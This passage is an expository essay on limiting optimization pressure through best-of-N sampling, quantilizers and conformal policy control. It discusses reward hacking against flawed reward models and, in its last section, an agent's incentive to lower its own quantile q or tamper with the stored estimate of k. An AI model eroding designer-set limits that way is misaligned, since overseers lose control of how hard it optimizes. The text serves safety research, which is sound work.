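Developers who use best-of-N sampling with language models face the same choice when they set N, which caps the likelihood ratio as 1/q does. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a broad class of methods, including best-of-N, the true reward inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. The paper also presents an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the best setting. Developers presumably need to measure the true reward, at least on a set of test questions, to find where it peaks.

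Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a formula for N. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary responses from the base model, R the maximum reward, and C the coverage, which measures how far a good policy departs from the base model (the good policy's average likelihood ratio). Leaving out constant factors, best-of-N falls short of the good policy by at most

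R × C × log(R/ε²)/N + ε√N

The first term shrinks as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a poor response that the reward model overrates. The best N is proportional to ε^(−2/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor, so if the reward model's error falls to an eighth, the best N is about four times as large.

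A quantilizer follows the same pattern if designers know the root-mean-square gap ε between U and the true utility. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected gap after quantilizing is at most ε/√q. If U is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best q is then (ε/100)^(2/3), or about 0.14 when ε is 5. Reducing ε to an eighth again allows four times as much selection. Because ε/√q grows more slowly than k/q as q shrinks, designers who know the root-mean-square gap can optimize more than those who know only that the average gap is equally small.

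Huang and colleagues also show that even at the best N, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-N is proportional to ε^(2/3), while a better method could reduce it to roughly ε when coverage is good. They warn that in practice it may be impossible to know where extra samples start to do harm, especially for an individual prompt, so developers may not find the best N.

InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-N, uses a parameter β to set the degree of caution separately from the amount of computation. It raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, which is the rule that Diffractor's analysis gave for a limit on the root-mean-square gap. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds however many samples the developers draw. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as the number of samples N increased,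 while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism didn't decline.

Developers still have to choose β. Its theoretical best value is ε/√C, but they may not know ε or C. How much the choice of method matters is also unsettled. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) has reopened that question under different assumptions.

### Measuring risk with data from a safe policy

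A more direct approach is to measure how much harm the selected actions do instead of assuming the worst. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a safe policy, which corresponds to γ, and a second policy trained for performance. The user sets an acceptable average loss α, such as a 20 per cent rate of failed attempts, and the method calculates how far the agent may depart from the safe policy.

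The method limits departure from the safe policy by capping the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the safe policy's. Each action gets the smaller of its probability under the trained policy and β times its probability under the safe one, and the method then rescales the results to add up to 1. The result is the safe policy when β is very small and the trained policy when β is very large.

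The method chooses β using recorded actions of the safe policy and the loss that followed each. It reweights these records to estimate the loss at a given β, adding an allowance for the next action as if that action will incur the greatest possible loss. It starts from the most cautious setting, raises β until the estimate exceeds α, and keeps the last value before that. Conformal methods are statistical techniques that use calibration data in this way to get a guarantee from a finite sample.

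With exact weights, the expected loss is at most α plus a term that depends on how stable the choice of β is when one record changes. In practice, Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights. The guarantee also requires the safe policy's average loss to be at most α, losses to have a known maximum, and the agent to keep meeting the same kinds of situation. It holds on average over situations, so it doesn't ensure that any particular action is safe.

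In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated biomolecular design task. The rate of infeasible proposals rose to nearly 80 per cent without control but stayed near the stated tolerance with it. Tolerances above 60 per cent gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Another experiment used a tolerance of 20 per cent.

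Designers could choose q in the same way. They would draw actions from γ, record the harm each one does, and compute the average harm within the top fraction q for several values of q, starting from q = 1. If the harmful actions rank low, this method permits a much smaller q than the worst-case formula does. The method requires people to recognize harm, including harms that nobody thought to put into U.

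### Harm too rare to appear in the data

All these methods work best for errors frequent enough to measure. A rare catastrophe is as hard to measure as rare delegation to a maximizer. If the worst hidden harm is 1,000,000, showing that k is at most 0.5 would take about six million draws in which that harm never occurs.

The conformal calculation has the same difficulty. Of n recorded draws from γ, about nq fall in the top fraction. The allowance for the next action is 1/(nq + 1) of the greatest possible loss, even if none of the recorded actions did any harm. At q = 0.01, the designers would need about 100 million draws to reduce this allowance to a millionth of the greatest possible loss.

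Gillen's bound and the formula for best-of-N also depend on averages, and a sample can miss the rare cases that dominate an average. If one policy in a million has a badly wrong estimate, a test on 10,000 examples will miss it 99 times out of 100. Both models also give utility or reward a fixed maximum and minimum, as Everitt and colleagues do, so a catastrophe can't count for more than the full range of the scale. Designers could widen the scale so that catastrophes count for more, but they would then need a much smaller relative error to allow the same amount of optimization.

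*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimizing a flawed measure depends critically on the tail of the distribution of its errors. If the tail is long, optimizing the measure can work against the goal. If designers knew the distributions of the errors and of the true values exactly, they could calculate which percentile of the ranking has the highest expected true value and take an action from there, with no need to randomize. But the answer can be very sensitive to small mistakes about either distribution, and ordinary data contain little information about the tail.

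It also matters whether the designers overestimate or underestimate k. In the table below, U is evenly spread and the designers use q = 0.1 because they believe that k is 0.5.

| True k | Best q | Guaranteed value at the best q | Guaranteed value at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 99 | 94.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 68.4 | 45 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | −405 |

Overestimating k a hundredfold lowers guaranteed value by about 4 units, while underestimating it by the same factor lowers it by 405. Designers should therefore use a cautious upper limit for k instead of their best guess. How well this works depends on the greatest harm the agent could do. After 10,000 draws without a harmful case, the upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3 in 10,000. If the greatest harm is 1,000, then k is at most 0.3 and the best q is about 0.08. If it is 1,000,000, k could be as high as 300,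 and the agent shouldn't act at all.

A principled way to choose q therefore exists. The best q follows from k, the distribution of U under γ, the number of decisions, and how their costs combine. Designers can estimate the distribution of U by drawing samples and scoring them, and for a task with limited stakes they can also put a usable limit on k. The rule fails when the possible harm is enormous and rare, which is also when designers would most want a guarantee.

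### Keeping q where the designers put it

An agent that ranks its options by U has no reason of its own to keep the q its designers chose, however carefully they chose it, because it can expect more U from a lower q. Gillen's best guess at a remedy was to penalize policies that gain much more power than the designers would expect of a quantilizer.

An agent with a worst-case goal would have reason to keep q at 0.1 only while its estimate of k stayed the same. If the agent calculates q from a stored estimate of k, that estimate needs as much protection as q does. Reducing the estimate from 0.5 to 0.005 would lower q to 0.01 without anyone changing q directly.

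The designers may be tempted to change q as well. A commenter on Gillen's post remarked that it will always be tempting to let an agent optimize slightly more, since each step does little extra damage and people may notice only after they have gone too far. The formula penalizes small cuts in q only slightly. In the evenly spread example, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.09 raises expected U by 0.5 and reduces the guaranteed value by only about 0.06. After ten such cuts of 10 per cent each, q is about 0.035 and expected U has risen to 98.3, which everyone can see, but the guaranteed value has fallen to about 84.

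Gillen agreed with the commenter but saw a slight advantage in his approach over the original quantilizer. Because q is calculated in his approach rather than chosen arbitrarily, he hoped people would be less tempted to change it. Anyone who wants a smaller q must at least argue for a lower k or a better error bound, and others can check that argument. This helps less with rare catastrophes, because the available data may fit both the old estimate and the new one.
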